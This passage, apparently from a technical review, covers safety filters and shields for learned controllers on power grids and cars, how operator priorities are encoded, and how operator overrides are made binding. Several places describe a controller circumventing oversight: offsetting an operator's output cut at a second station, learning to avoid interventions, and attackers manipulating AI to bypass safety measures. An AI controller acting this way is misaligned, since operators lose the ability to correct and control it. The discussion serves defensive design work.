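In another example, a drone follows a slower one, and the switching condition printed in the paper appears to be wrong. If the follower is 10 m/s faster and brakes at 2 m/s², it closes the gap by 25 metres while slowing to the leader's speed. Checking once a second should add 10 metres, making 35 metres on top of the minimum distance. The printed condition gives 24 metres, and it would require even less room if the monitor checked less often. The mistake may be only in the text, since the proof is in a separate file. Even so, a person has to check that the formula describes the drone, because a theorem prover checks only that the conclusion follows from the formula.

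Slagel and colleagues say their work doesn't address the many difficulties of installing runtime assurance in an industrial system. Runtime assurance also adds hardware and software that can fail, and gives an attacker another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using it where a simple controller would meet the requirements.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch either accepts a command or replaces it completely. Other filters change the command only as much as necessary. The usual mathematical tool for this is a control barrier function, h, which measures the distance to the edge of the safe region. It is positive inside the region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter enforces the condition

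dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. Far from the edge, h is large, so it may fall quickly. As the system approaches the edge, the permitted rate shrinks, and at the edge h may not fall at all.

Suppose a battery must keep a reserve of energy for emergencies. Let h be the energy above the reserve, in kilowatt-hours. If losses are negligible, discharging at P kilowatts reduces h at a rate of P, so the condition becomes

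P ≤ α·h

If α = 2 per hour and the battery holds 10 kWh above the reserve, it may discharge at no more than 2 × 10 = 20 kW. The filter would then reduce a 35 kW request from the learned controller to 20 kW. With 40 kWh above the reserve, the limit is 80 kW, and the filter passes the same request unchanged.

If the controller keeps requesting 35 kW after the battery has fallen to 10 kWh, the filter lowers its limit as the charge falls. Half an hour later, 3.7 kWh remain above the reserve, so the filter allows 7.4 kW. The charge keeps approaching the reserve but never reaches it.

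The value of α sets how early the filter acts. With α = 6 per hour, the 35 kW request would pass until less than 6 kWh remained above the reserve, and the filter would then have to cut power much more quickly. Both settings protect the reserve, so designers can choose between early, gentle corrections and late, abrupt ones.

When a controller sets several values at once, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

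minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

where u_des is the learned controller's command, u is the command that the filter sends, and the double bars denote the distance between them. For many systems this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

The command a safety filter chooses also depends on how it measures distance from the controller's request. Suppose a controller requests 30 kW from one battery and 20 kW from another, but their shared cable can carry only 40 kW. With equal weights, the nearest permitted command cuts each request by 5 kW, to 25 and 15 kW. If the first battery supplies a clinic, its operator may want to protect that supply. With a weight of four on the squared change to the first battery, the filter sends 28 and 12 kW. Both commands are equally safe for the cable, so a weight in a safety filter can reflect an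 operator's priority.

Finding a suitable h can be difficult. For the car approaching a lorry, distance alone won't work, because the accelerator and brakes change the speed first and the distance only afterwards. The designers have to include the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the lorry, v is the car's speed and b is the braking rate. With b = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when the lorry is 120 metres away. At 80 metres it may no longer accelerate, and at 60 metres it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. The Simplex switch would do nothing until about 42 metres and then brake at the full 5 m/s². Passengers would probably prefer the barrier filter, although it starts to restrict the controller much earlier.

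### Simulating a command before allowing it

A predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the learned controller's command, keeps the system inside the envelope and ends in a safe state. It sends only the first command in the sequence, then repeats the search at the next step. Because it doesn't depend on a single fixed recovery manoeuvre, as a Simplex monitor does, it can allow more of the learned controller's commands, but it has to solve a larger problem at each step.

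Many grid actions are discrete, such as opening a line or leaving it closed. A filter can't partly open a line, so when it blocks an action it must choose a substitute from a list. The grid shield described at the start, which simulates each action before allowing it, is a filter of this kind.

A shield has to predict at least as far ahead as its slowest necessary remedy takes to work. The power line in the earlier thermal example overheats about 18 minutes after its load jumps from 70% to 105% of its rating. A shield that checks only the temperature, five minutes ahead and every five minutes, would not predict the breach until minute 15. The remaining three minutes are too few if a power station needs 15 minutes to change its output. Checking the current instead would give an earlier warning, but would also block short overloads that the operator allows.

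### Two grid experiments

In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) designed an early filter for controlling grid frequency. They tested it on a simulated grid with nine connection points, three generators, three uncontrolled loads and three controllable devices such as batteries. The controller acted every 0.05 seconds and had to keep each generator's angle within 0.1 radians (about 6°) of its normal value.

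The researchers first calculated a set of states in which a simple linear controller could keep the grid indefinitely, as long as the loads stayed within assumed bounds. For each state in this set, they could then describe all the actions that would keep the grid in the set at the next step. Their filter maps every possible output of a neural network onto one of these safe actions. Suppose a battery can safely absorb up to 2 MW or supply up to 6 MW, and the linear controller would have it supply 1 MW. If the network outputs 0, the battery supplies 1 MW. If it outputs 1, the battery supplies 6 MW, and if it outputs 0.5, the battery supplies 3.5 MW, halfway between the two. The network can't select an unsafe action, and the filter doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem while the grid is running.

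Tabas and Zhang trained the network for 200 runs of five simulated seconds each. In the runs they show, the angles stayed within the limit during both training and testing. With a comparison network trained with a penalty, the angles exceeded the limit at first and stayed within it later in training, but exceeded it again in testing.

The filtered network also had lower running costs than the linear controller, but this is less impressive because the researchers had chosen the linear controller to make the safe set as large as possible, not to keep costs low.

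The 2026 preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tested a shield on larger simulated grids. It compared a hierarchical controller, in which a network chose a general goal and a lower layer carried it out, with a single network that chose grid actions directly. Training used a grid with 14 substations. Each test lasted up to 200 steps, or almost 17 hours at the simulator's usual five minutes per step.

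In one set of 20 tests, the grid lost a line. The controllers then ran on a larger grid without retraining. A loading of 1 means a line is at its limit, and a veto is a command the shield blocked.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line lost | Single network | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Single network with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
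| | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Single network | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Safety filter without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical without filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

With the shield, the single network survived about three times as long after losing a line. But its average peak loading was still 14% above the limit, even though the paper describes this as a hard limit that the shield enforces at all times. One likely reason is that the shield replaced blocked commands with no action, according to the paper's appendix. Doing nothing keeps the controller from making an overload worse but doesn't remove one that the lost line has already caused. In Simplex terms, the shield had a monitor and a switch but no effective backup controller. The main text instead describes substituting the safe action that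 changes the fewest controls, so it isn't clear which version produced the results.

The hierarchical controller did much better, but the shield blocked only about one of its commands every 800 steps, so most of the improvement seems to come from the controller. The paper doesn't report how the hierarchical controller performed with a lost line and no shield, so the controller's effect can't be separated from the shield's.

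On the larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the single network without a shield, so this test provides little evidence about whether the shield helps a controller survive on an unfamiliar grid. The shield reduced the hierarchical controller's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the single network peaked at 0.88 without one. The preprint has one author and still contains a draft note about inserting charts, so its numbers need confirmation.

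Both experiments were simulations, and in both the filter's model closely matched the simulated grid. Tabas and Zhang left changes in the grid's layout to future work. The hierarchical controller's shield used the simulator's own model. According to the preprint, a real grid would need a fast and reliable approximation instead.

### What the guarantee depends on

A filter's guarantee is a statement about a model, and it holds on the real system only under certain conditions.

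**The model has to be accurate enough.** Small errors are not always dangerous. If the battery from the earlier example loses 5% of its energy in conversion, its charge falls slightly faster than the filter predicts, but the permitted power still shrinks to zero as the charge approaches the reserve. Constant errors are worse. Suppose another device draws 4 kW from the battery and the filter's model doesn't include it. If the battery starts 10 kWh above its reserve and the controller always takes the most power allowed, the charge falls below the reserve after about 54 minutes.

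**Disturbances have to stay within known bounds.** No filter could protect the reserve if the hidden load could be any size. If the designers know that the load is never more than 4 kW, they can subtract 4 kW from the limit. At 10 kWh above the reserve, the filter would then allow 16 kW instead of 20. At less than 2 kWh above the reserve, it would make the battery charge to cover the possible load.

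**The sensors have to be reliable.** If the charge meter reads 3 kWh too high, a filter that works as designed will still let the battery settle 3 kWh below its reserve. Designers can subtract an error of known size from the reading, but that doesn't help when a sensor fails completely. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and doesn't act on a failed navigation system, which might otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. On an automated car, the filter may rely on the same cameras and vision model as the learned controller. If the vision model misses a pedestrian, neither the filter nor the controller will brake.

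**The filter has to update its limits in time.** The 20 kW limit is safe only if the filter updates it as the battery discharges. If the filter updated it only once an hour, the controller could draw 20 kWh from the battery when only 10 kWh were available. With α = 2 per hour, the filter has to update the limit at least every 30 minutes. A car may need updates many times a second, and a filter that simulates several possible paths may run too slowly on the available computer to provide them.

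**A safe action has to exist.** A battery can normally protect its reserve by stopping discharge. But if it must also supply at least 5 kW to a clinic and has less than 2.5 kWh above the reserve, no command satisfies both requirements. The optimisation then has no solution, so the designers must decide in advance what the filter does. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases. They also note that the shortest way back into the safe region is not always best. If a collision is unavoidable, for example, it may be better to reduce the damage.

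### Overcaution and reliance on the filter

Critics object that filters are overcautious because they must prepare for a worst case that rarely happens. Allowing for both the 3 kWh meter error and the 4 kW hidden load would reduce the battery's limit from 20 kW to 10 kW. The owner would lose half the permitted power even on days when the meter was right and the hidden load was off.

Designers can recover some of this by using a more accurate meter, which reduces the allowance for error, or a better backup controller, which enlarges the recoverable set. They can also raise α so that the filter acts later. Hobbs and colleagues compared four filters on a simple model of a vehicle approaching an obstacle. All four allowed the vehicle to operate in similar regions, although the barrier filters were slightly more cautious than the Simplex ones.

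A filter doesn't always reduce performance. On the small grid under normal conditions, the single network survived for an average of 188 steps with the shield and 164 without it. But a version that chose random actions behind the shield lasted only 102 steps, so a filter can't make up for a bad controller. In cases like the battery, some of the power loss is necessary for the guarantee. Assuming smaller errors than the real ones would reduce that loss, but it would also remove the guarantee.

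An overly cautious filter can make a system less safe if people respond by turning it off. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore treated nuisance activations as a safety problem, and designers of filters for power plants or trains have good reason to do the same.

Another objection is that a policy trained behind a filter may rely on it. Suppose a battery controller earns money for every kilowatt-hour it sells. Behind the filter, it can always request 100 kW and receive the maximum permitted power, so it earns as much as a controller that learned to request only that maximum. Training therefore doesn't teach it to protect the reserve. If someone later disables the filter with 10 kWh left above the reserve, the battery will discharge at 100 kW and reach the reserve in six minutes.

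One remedy is to subtract a small amount from the reward whenever the filter changes a command. This penalty would be too weak to protect the reserve by itself, but the filter still does that. Developers can also test the controller in simulation with the filter off to find out how much it depends on the filter. If the filter fails in service, the backup controller should take over so the learned controller never runs unprotected.

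In Tabas and Zhang's design, the network relies completely on the filter. The network's output only indicates a position within the set of safe actions, so it has no meaning without the filter. This is acceptable if engineers treat the two as a single controller and never run one without the other, but they cannot use cautious behavior learned by the network as a second layer of protection.

There is little evidence on how serious this problem is. Neither grid experiment reports training a policy behind a filter and then removing the filter, and Hobbs and colleagues call how best to include filters in training an open research question. Until there are better results, an operator should ask for the test with the filter off before accepting a controller that was trained behind one.

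## How are operator priorities written so that a controller cannot trade them away?

A safety filter usually leaves a learned controller many permitted actions, and the controller picks the one that scores best. Designers must therefore build the operator's priorities into that score, or into whatever makes the final choice. The simplest method is to add up weighted scores for each objective, but, as with a penalty for breaking a safety limit, a large enough gain on one objective can then outweigh a loss on a more important one.

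### How a weighted sum fails

Suppose a grid operator's rule is never to cut customers off to save money. The designers express this by charging the controller €10,000 for every megawatt-hour (MWh) of demand it fails to serve. One evening, plan A would serve everyone but cost €60,000 more than plan B, which would leave 5 MWh unserved. The charge for plan B is €50,000, so it is still €10,000 cheaper overall. The controller picks plan B and breaks the operator's rule, even though it has correctly minimized its total cost.

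At €20,000 per MWh, the charge rises to €100,000 and the controller picks plan A. But it would still cut off the same customers on a day when serving them costs €150,000 more. Small cuts are even harder to prevent. If a plan saves €60,000 by cutting off 0.1 MWh, only a weight above €600,000 per MWh will prevent the cut. To rule out every such trade, designers would have to know the largest possible saving and the smallest possible cut. Very large weights can also spoil training, because a rare charge of millions of euros obscures the differences of a few hundred euros from which the controller learns to run the grid cheaply.

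### Hard constraints and strict order

A hard constraint of zero lost load excludes plan B at any price, but it can be infeasible. If a storm leaves 200 MW of supply for 250 MW of demand, no plan satisfies it.

A lexicographic order avoids this. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. The controller first finds the smallest possible loss of load and discards every plan that loses more. It then picks the cheapest of the remaining plans. In the storm, it keeps only the plans that cut exactly 50 MW. This way it always has a plan to choose from, and it never cuts more load to save money.

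The drawback of a strict order is that it ignores large gains for lower priorities. Railways often rank trains. American law, for example, generally gives Amtrak's passenger trains preference over freight. Suppose a freight train needs three minutes to clear a junction and an express will arrive in two and a half. A strict order would hold the freight train for 20 minutes, until the next gap, to save the express 30 seconds.

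Designers can fix this with a tolerance. If express delays within one minute of the best achievable count as equal, the freight train goes first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formal definition for learned controllers. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π on priority i. Starting with the set Π₀ of all policies, each step keeps

Πᵢ = {π in Πᵢ₋₁ : max Jᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}

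where the maximum is over the policies that survived the previous step and εᵢ is the tolerance for priority i.

A tolerance lets the controller trade away some of a higher priority. A controller that applies the priority order afresh every five minutes, with a tolerance of 0.1 MWh of lost load, could cut off 0.1 MWh each time to save a single euro, which adds up to 28.8 MWh a day. For lost load, the tolerance should be zero or apply to the day's total.

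### Training a network to follow a strict order

The formal definition compares expected totals, so a policy can do well on average and still occasionally incur a very large loss. Training rarely finds the best possible network, so the 2022 paper adds a weaker definition that compares a policy only with similar ones. If training gets stuck at a mediocre result on the first priority, it optimises the lower priorities around that result.

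Some methods give each priority a threshold, beyond which further improvement doesn't count. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the few earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees, and that some couldn't reach the goal they were trained for. The main obstacle is that the Bellman equation, on which much of reinforcement learning relies, doesn't apply. It calculates the best action from the current state alone, but with a threshold the best action can also depend on the past. If an operator accepts ten minutes of overload a day, a six-minute overload at noon is acceptable only if there were no more than four minutes of overload that morning. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they tested on benchmark problems and describe only as potentially solving these difficulties.

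Until such methods mature, it seems safer to apply the ranking outside the network. The network can propose several actions, and an ordinary program can simulate them and choose one using the operator's ranking. If the simulation is accurate, a proposal's gains on a lower priority cannot make up for losses on a higher one. The network may still fail to propose the best action.

### Rulebooks

Drivers follow many rules, and nobody has a complete ranking of them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method that works with an incomplete ranking. They used this method on self-driving cars at the developer nuTonomy. Each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome violates it, such as how many seconds the car spends outside its lane. The rulebook ranks the rules in a pre-order, which means that one rule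 may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or the rulebook may not compare them (*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose a parked van blocks part of the lane and a pedestrian stands beside it. The car could pass wide, crossing the centre line by 1.2 metres, or pass close, crossing by half a metre but leaving the pedestrian too little room. If clearance from pedestrians outranks staying in lane, the car passes wide.

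Now suppose the car could spend two seconds less in the oncoming lane by exceeding the speed limit by 5 km/h. If the rulebook doesn't rank the lane rule against the speed limit, neither outcome is better under the rulebook. The car still has to choose one, so its designers need to specify a tie-break. Otherwise the decision may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the rules.

Leaving rules unranked spares designers from inventing priorities that no one has agreed on. Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, so a developer could adapt it to another country's traffic laws without undoing earlier decisions.

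### Penalty prices in a control room

Control rooms encoded rankings long before learned controllers arrived. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs software that sets the output of power stations in eastern and southern Australia every five minutes. Sometimes the constraints conflict and the software would find no solution. AEMO's *Constraint Relaxation Procedure* (2017) calls such a failure "not acceptable", and avoids it by giving every constraint a price at which the software may violate it:

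penalty = factor × market price cap × megawatts of violation

The software violates the constraints with the lowest factors first. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) lists dozens of types, including these:

| Constraint | Factor |
|---|---|
| How fast a generator can change its output | 1,155 |
| Capacity of a link between regions | 1,150 |
| A generator's maximum available output | 370 |
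| "Satisfactory" network limits, which protect equipment after a failure | 360 |
| Serving all of a region's demand | 150 |
| Secure stability limits | 35 |
| Secure thermal limits | 30 |
| Frequency reserves | 10 to 4 |

AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* lists a newer schedule from December 2025.

In AEMO's worked example, one region needs 300 MW but has only a 100 MW generator and a link that can securely import 150 MW, so it is 50 MW short. Overloading the link by 50 MW costs 30 times the price cap of $14,200 per MWh, or $21.3 million an hour. Cutting customers off would cost $106.5 million, and running the generator above its maximum would cost $262.7 million. The software overloads the link because that costs the least.

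This order makes sense because a thermal limit usually allows much more time than the five minutes until the next calculation. Satisfactory limits rank above supplying customers. Under the schedule, "Load shedding would be used in order to remain within these limits".

AEMO's penalties still form a weighted sum, like the charge of €10,000 per MWh, but AEMO has made its priorities much harder to trade away. Nearly all penalty prices are above the market price cap, so the software uses all available offers, however expensive, before it violates a constraint. AEMO also leaves gaps between the penalty factors, because several lower penalties can add up to more than a higher one. The factor is 150 for failing to serve demand and 35 for violating a stability limit. If cutting 1 MW of demand would relieve four stability limits by 1 MW each, the software leaves the customers connected, since 4 ×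 35 is 140. With five such limits, the total is 175 and the software cuts them off. The ranking therefore holds only when few enough violations occur together.

Penalty prices rank priorities and don't measure economic value. In the worked example, the penalty would raise the electricity price in the region short of supply to $426,050 per MWh. AEMO therefore reruns the calculation with the link's limit relaxed and publishes a price of $60.

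The factor of 150 also doesn't determine which customers lose supply. Grid companies typically decide that with load-shedding lists. They divide the network into blocks, put hospitals and other essential services last or exempt them, and share the remaining cuts in rotation. Because a switch disconnects everyone behind it, the companies often rank sections of the network rather than individual customers. A learned controller that can open those switches needs the list as well as a penalty for lost load.

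### Offering the operator several plans

Weights, orders and rulebooks all require someone to state priorities in advance. Software can instead calculate several good plans and let the operator choose. It only has to discard dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining plans form the Pareto front.

Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, calculated such a front for part of the Dutch high-voltage grid, using data from its operator, TenneT. A plan sets the grid's topology, or layout, for each hour of the next day. Operators change the topology by opening couplers inside substations, which splits a substation electrically and sends power along other lines. In the reference topology, all couplers are closed.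 TenneT had already identified four quantities to minimise when it developed its GridOptions planning tool:

- the worst line loading after any single failure, at any time of day
- topological depth, the largest number of extra electrical sections that open couplers create at one time
- the number of times the topology changes, since switching wears equipment and carries a small risk of error
- the number of hours away from the reference topology

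Each hour has about 20,000 to 39,000 available topologies, so a day has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. To make the problem manageable, the researchers grouped consecutive hours with the same topology into blocks. With at most five topology changes, for example, there are only 44,552 ways to divide a day into blocks. For each division, their algorithm finds the lowest worst-case loading at each permitted depth, with and without the reference topology in each block.

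The test used one very congested day, when the reference topology would have led to loadings of up to 144%. The algorithm found 83 distinct trade-offs in less than three minutes, not counting the flow calculations for each topology. One plan kept the worst loading to about 80%, but it needed five changes and a depth of three. Others stayed below 100% with a single change, or with a depth of two.

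Only 14 of the 83 trade-off plans avoided the reference topology all day, and these included every plan that kept all lines below 100% of their limits after any single failure. The other 69 would therefore leave a line at or above its limit after some failure. An operator who treats N−1 security as a hard constraint can discard those 69 first and then weigh the rest by switching effort and complexity.

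Groeneveld and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, which improves plans by random changes and recombination. After 30 minutes, its best version had found nine of the 83 trade-offs, none of them below 100%. An operator who saw only those nine might conclude that the overloads were unavoidable. Operators can choose only from the plans they are shown, and the same applies when a learned controller proposes them.

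The study covers only one day and treats the forecasts as certain. It uses the linear approximation of power flow, so it doesn't check voltage or stability. The four objectives also leave out the risk of failing to meet demand.

*Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) uses a quality-diversity search, which looks for good plans that differ from each other. The search sorts plans into 552 cells according to how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how much equipment they reconnect. It compares a new plan only with the plan already in its cell, so a complicated plan cannot replace a simple one, even if it relieves more overload.

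The researchers tested one congested moment on each of two real grids. They measured overload by adding up how much each line would be overloaded in the failure that affects it most. On the first grid, the best plans reduced this total from 1,269 to 160 MW. On the second, the best plan disconnected two lines, split two substations and reduced the total from 2,637 to 905 MW. Another plan reached 918 MW without splitting any substations. Westerbeck and colleagues think operators would probably prefer this simpler plan, because the 13 MW difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors. A search for the lowest overload alone would have returned only the more complicated plan.

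The method still uses weights within each cell, where one line overloaded in normal operation counts as much as 200 MW of overload after a failure. But this weighting can't trade overload against switching effort, because plans in the same cell require similar effort. A bigger practical problem is that only 16.9% of the candidates on the second grid passed a full power-flow check. Even the best plans left overloads, which operators would have to remove by changing power stations' output. Planners at two European grid operators are evaluating the method, which takes less than 15 minutes in total.

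These searches are too slow for a controller that has to act within seconds, so an operator could instead choose beforehand between trained policies. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained sets of policies with three rewards: one for spare line capacity, one for staying close to the default topology and one for switching rarely. Their method trains a policy for one set of reward weights, evaluates it, and then trains the next policy with the weights expected to bring the largest improvement.

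The policies were tested on a simulated grid with five substations, where a full run lasts a week. When an attacker disconnected lines up to four times a day, the chosen multi-objective policies kept the grid running for 90% of the week on average, compared with 66% for policies trained only on line capacity. With at most two disconnections a day, the figures were 98% and 59%.

The advantage is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because the researchers compared the longest-surviving policy from each set with a single policy and used only two test weeks. The single-objective policies also did worse with fewer attacks, which is odd. In contrast, Zetto and colleagues found that combining several objectives in the reward made the controller much worse on their grid with 14 substations. Neither result is strong evidence about a national grid.

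Each policy in the set also maximises a weighted sum, and some good compromises are not the best choice under any weights. Suppose one plan leaves 10 MW of overload and needs no switching, a second leaves no overload and needs 10 switching actions, and a third leaves 6 MW and needs 6 actions. If the two weights add up to 1, the third plan always has a weighted penalty of 6, while at least one of the others has a penalty of 5 or less. An operator may well want the third plan, but this kind of training wouldn't search for it.

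### When the stated priorities are incomplete

A serious objection to all these methods is that operators can't state everything they care about. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on topology changes and reports that optimisation software can directly include only four. The other ten include short-circuit currents, staff availability and whether a change would complicate restoring the grid after a blackout. A controller can trade any of these ten away without anyone noticing, because they aren't in its score.

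Gardner and colleagues built a prototype in which operators review the software's plan, confirm, edit or forbid individual actions, and then rerun the optimisation. They tried it on 12 hours of a benchmark grid modelled on Germany's. The first plan had 76 switching actions, many of them from alternating between two topologies. Fixing either topology worsened the objective, which is based mainly on cost, by at most 0.5%. The researchers then fixed the better one and simplified the earlier hours, which reduced the plan to 10 actions and left the objective 0.2% worse than in the first plan.

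The final plan wasn't among the software's original options because it included a topology that the researchers had edited by hand. This shows what a person can add, but the researchers acted as the operator themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the process would work in a busy control room.

Correcting one plan doesn't change the ranking, so if operators reject plans for the same reason week after week, the company should review the ranking itself. AEMO, for example, may change its penalty factors during operation if the software produces unreasonable results, but it has to notify the market. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces a notice that adds a constraint for periods of very low demand, with a factor of 3, and adjusts other factors to manage a potential conflict between two constraints.

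In Western Australia's separate market, AEMO must publish its reasons for any urgent change to the dispatch software and propose a formal amendment if the problem isn't temporary, according to its *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm*. AEMO must also report every quarter how often the software relaxed each type of constraint, according to its report for the second quarter of 2025. A company with a learned controller could keep a similar record of which proposals operators rejected and why.

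Letting the controller learn from rejections automatically would be risky. An overworked operator may reject any complicated plan, and the controller would learn to save the operator effort when it should be protecting supply. Operators may also disagree with each other. If one shift rejects plans that switch too often and another rejects plans that run lines too close to their limits, a controller fitted to both will average the two objections, in effect using a weighted sum that nobody chose. The company has to decide which objection comes first and write that into the ranking.

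## What authority does the operator keep, and what do the rules require?

An operator can reject a learned controller's plan only if the controller waits for an answer. Some controllers need approval for every action, some wait a few minutes for an answer and then act without one, and some act at once and leave the operator to reverse it. Few binding rules specify which kind the owner of a grid or a railway must choose, and most of the official advice is voluntary.

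### Five levels of authority

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in ten minutes, and a learned controller calculates that discharging a nearby battery at 30 MW would prevent this. The battery needs a minute to reach that output, so the decision has to come within nine minutes. The controller could have any of five levels of authority over the battery.

| Level | What the controller does | What happens if the operator does nothing |
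|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows the proposal, which the operator carries out by hand | The line disconnects |
| Action after approval | Prepares the command and sends it once the operator agrees | The line disconnects |
| Action unless vetoed | Announces the command and sends it after three minutes unless the operator refuses | The battery discharges after three minutes |
| Action with override | Sends the command at once, and the operator can stop or reverse it | The battery discharges at once |
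| Action without a human | Sends the command at once, and nobody can intervene | The battery discharges at once |

The decision-support tools in ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) are at the first level. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, says they give its operators real-time recommendations. Automatic load-shedding is at the last level, because it disconnects customers before anyone can object. But load-shedding follows a fixed rule that engineers wrote for one narrow purpose. The same authority is much harder to justify for a learned controller with many possible actions.

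If an operator has a veto instead of having to approve each action, proposals the operator doesn't answer go ahead instead of being blocked. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are good and 50 are harmful, and the operator answers 90% of each kind in time and always judges them correctly. If the controller needs approval, 95 good actions are blocked and no harmful ones happen. If it can act unless vetoed, all the good actions happen, but so do five harmful ones. The veto is therefore better if a harmful action does less than 19 times as much damage as a missed good one. If 200 of the proposals were harmful, that threshold would fall to four times.

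The share of unanswered proposals cancels out of this comparison, so a slow operator is not in itself a reason to prefer a veto. The choice depends on how often the controller is right and how serious each kind of mistake is. The calculation assumes that operators judge correctly and answer equally often under both arrangements, which may not be true in a real control room.

An owner can also give one controller different levels of authority for different actions. It might discharge a battery by itself, need approval to open a line, and only advise on disconnecting customers. Whether the operator can undo an action matters when choosing its level. An operator can stop a battery from discharging within seconds but can't undo a routing decision once the train has passed the junction.

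### AI4REALNET's three modes

AI4REALNET, the European project that tests software for grids, railways and air traffic, uses a coarser scale of three modes. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists them as full human control, human–AI co-learning and trustworthy full AI-based control.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues define three modes of control by who does what. Under full human control, the software may gather information and even decide what to do, but a person carries out every action. In the middle mode, the person and the software can each observe, decide and act independently, so each needs information about what the other is doing. If they are meant to learn from each other, the researchers suggest that the software may need to hold back and offer specific advice that the person can accept, reject or change. Under full AI-based control, the software performs simple, self-contained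 functions by itself, and the operator combines these to accomplish a task.

Advice clearly belongs to the first mode. Approval fits best in the second, since the software carries out the action once the person accepts it. Veto and override could belong to the second or third, depending on how closely the person follows the work. Action without a human has no exact equivalent, because even full AI-based control keeps an operator who chooses the functions. The system must also be able to fall back, if it develops a fault, to a lower level of automation where people can intervene in detail.

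The Dutch GridOptions tool offers only the first mode. It presents evidence for and against several plans to keep operators from trusting or dismissing a single recommendation too readily. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want to explore more advanced modes only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable, so a learned controller would gain authority in stages.

### What makes an override binding

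An on-screen stop button may work only by sending a message to the learned controller's own software. If that software has crashed, the button does nothing. A binding override therefore needs a separate command path from the operator's console to the equipment. Engineers can test this path by shutting down the learned controller's computer and checking that the operator can still set the battery to any permitted output.

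Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, gives a good reason for this separation in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026). It warns that nobody can fully test or explain an AI system, and it expects much of the overall reliability to come from the surrounding equipment and people.

**Command precedence.** Many devices follow the latest command they receive. If the operator sets a battery's power to zero and the learned controller sends a new 30 MW command every five seconds, the operator's command lasts five seconds at most. The battery's own controls should therefore rank commands by source and hold the operator's command until the operator releases it.

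It is harder to decide whether the operator should also outrank the safety filter. The European train control system applies the emergency brake against the driver's wishes, whereas fighter pilots could turn off their ground-collision system. Both arrangements can make sense, because an operator can have authority over the learned controller without having authority over the envelope. But an operator who knows that a sensor is faulty needs a way to override a filter that relies on it. This override is better as a separate, recorded procedure than as a side effect of the ordinary stop button.

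A controller can also undo the effect of an override while still complying with it. Suppose a crew is working near a power line, and the operator reduces the flow on the line by cutting a power station's output by 20 MW. A controller rewarded for meeting demand at low cost might raise the output of a second station behind the same line by the same amount, which would restore the original flow. To prevent this, the operator must be able to set a limit on the flow itself that applies to every action the controller takes.

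If a controller loses reward whenever an operator intervenes, it may learn to avoid interventions, for example by keeping a line just below the level that sets off an alarm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) showed that some standard learning methods can, in the long run, learn as if the interruptions had never happened, while others need modification to do so. Developers who train on control-room records should check whether their method needs modification.

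**Operator-set bounds.** If an operator limits the battery to 20 MW, that limit should be stored where the learned controller can read but not change it, such as in the battery's inverter. Otherwise a software update or an attacker who takes over the controller could raise it. CISA and ASD's ACSC list manipulating AI systems to bypass safety measures among the risks for industrial plant. They also advise owners to specify in supplier contracts when certain AI features can be turned off, and to keep control of that decision themselves.

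If an AI system only gives advice, the owner can go further and remove its path for sending commands to the equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system standing access back in. A system connected this way can't operate the equipment even if someone changes its settings.

**Smooth transfer.** Taking over from a learned controller can itself disturb the plant. Suppose the learned controller holds a power station at 80 MW, and the operator switches to a conventional controller with the output

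u = K·e + I

where e is the difference between the target and the measured value, K is a fixed gain, and I is a term that has built up from past differences. If K is 0.5 and e is 10 MW, the first term is 5 MW. If I still has a value of 45 MW from the last time this controller ran, the output drops from 80 to 50 MW at the moment of transfer.

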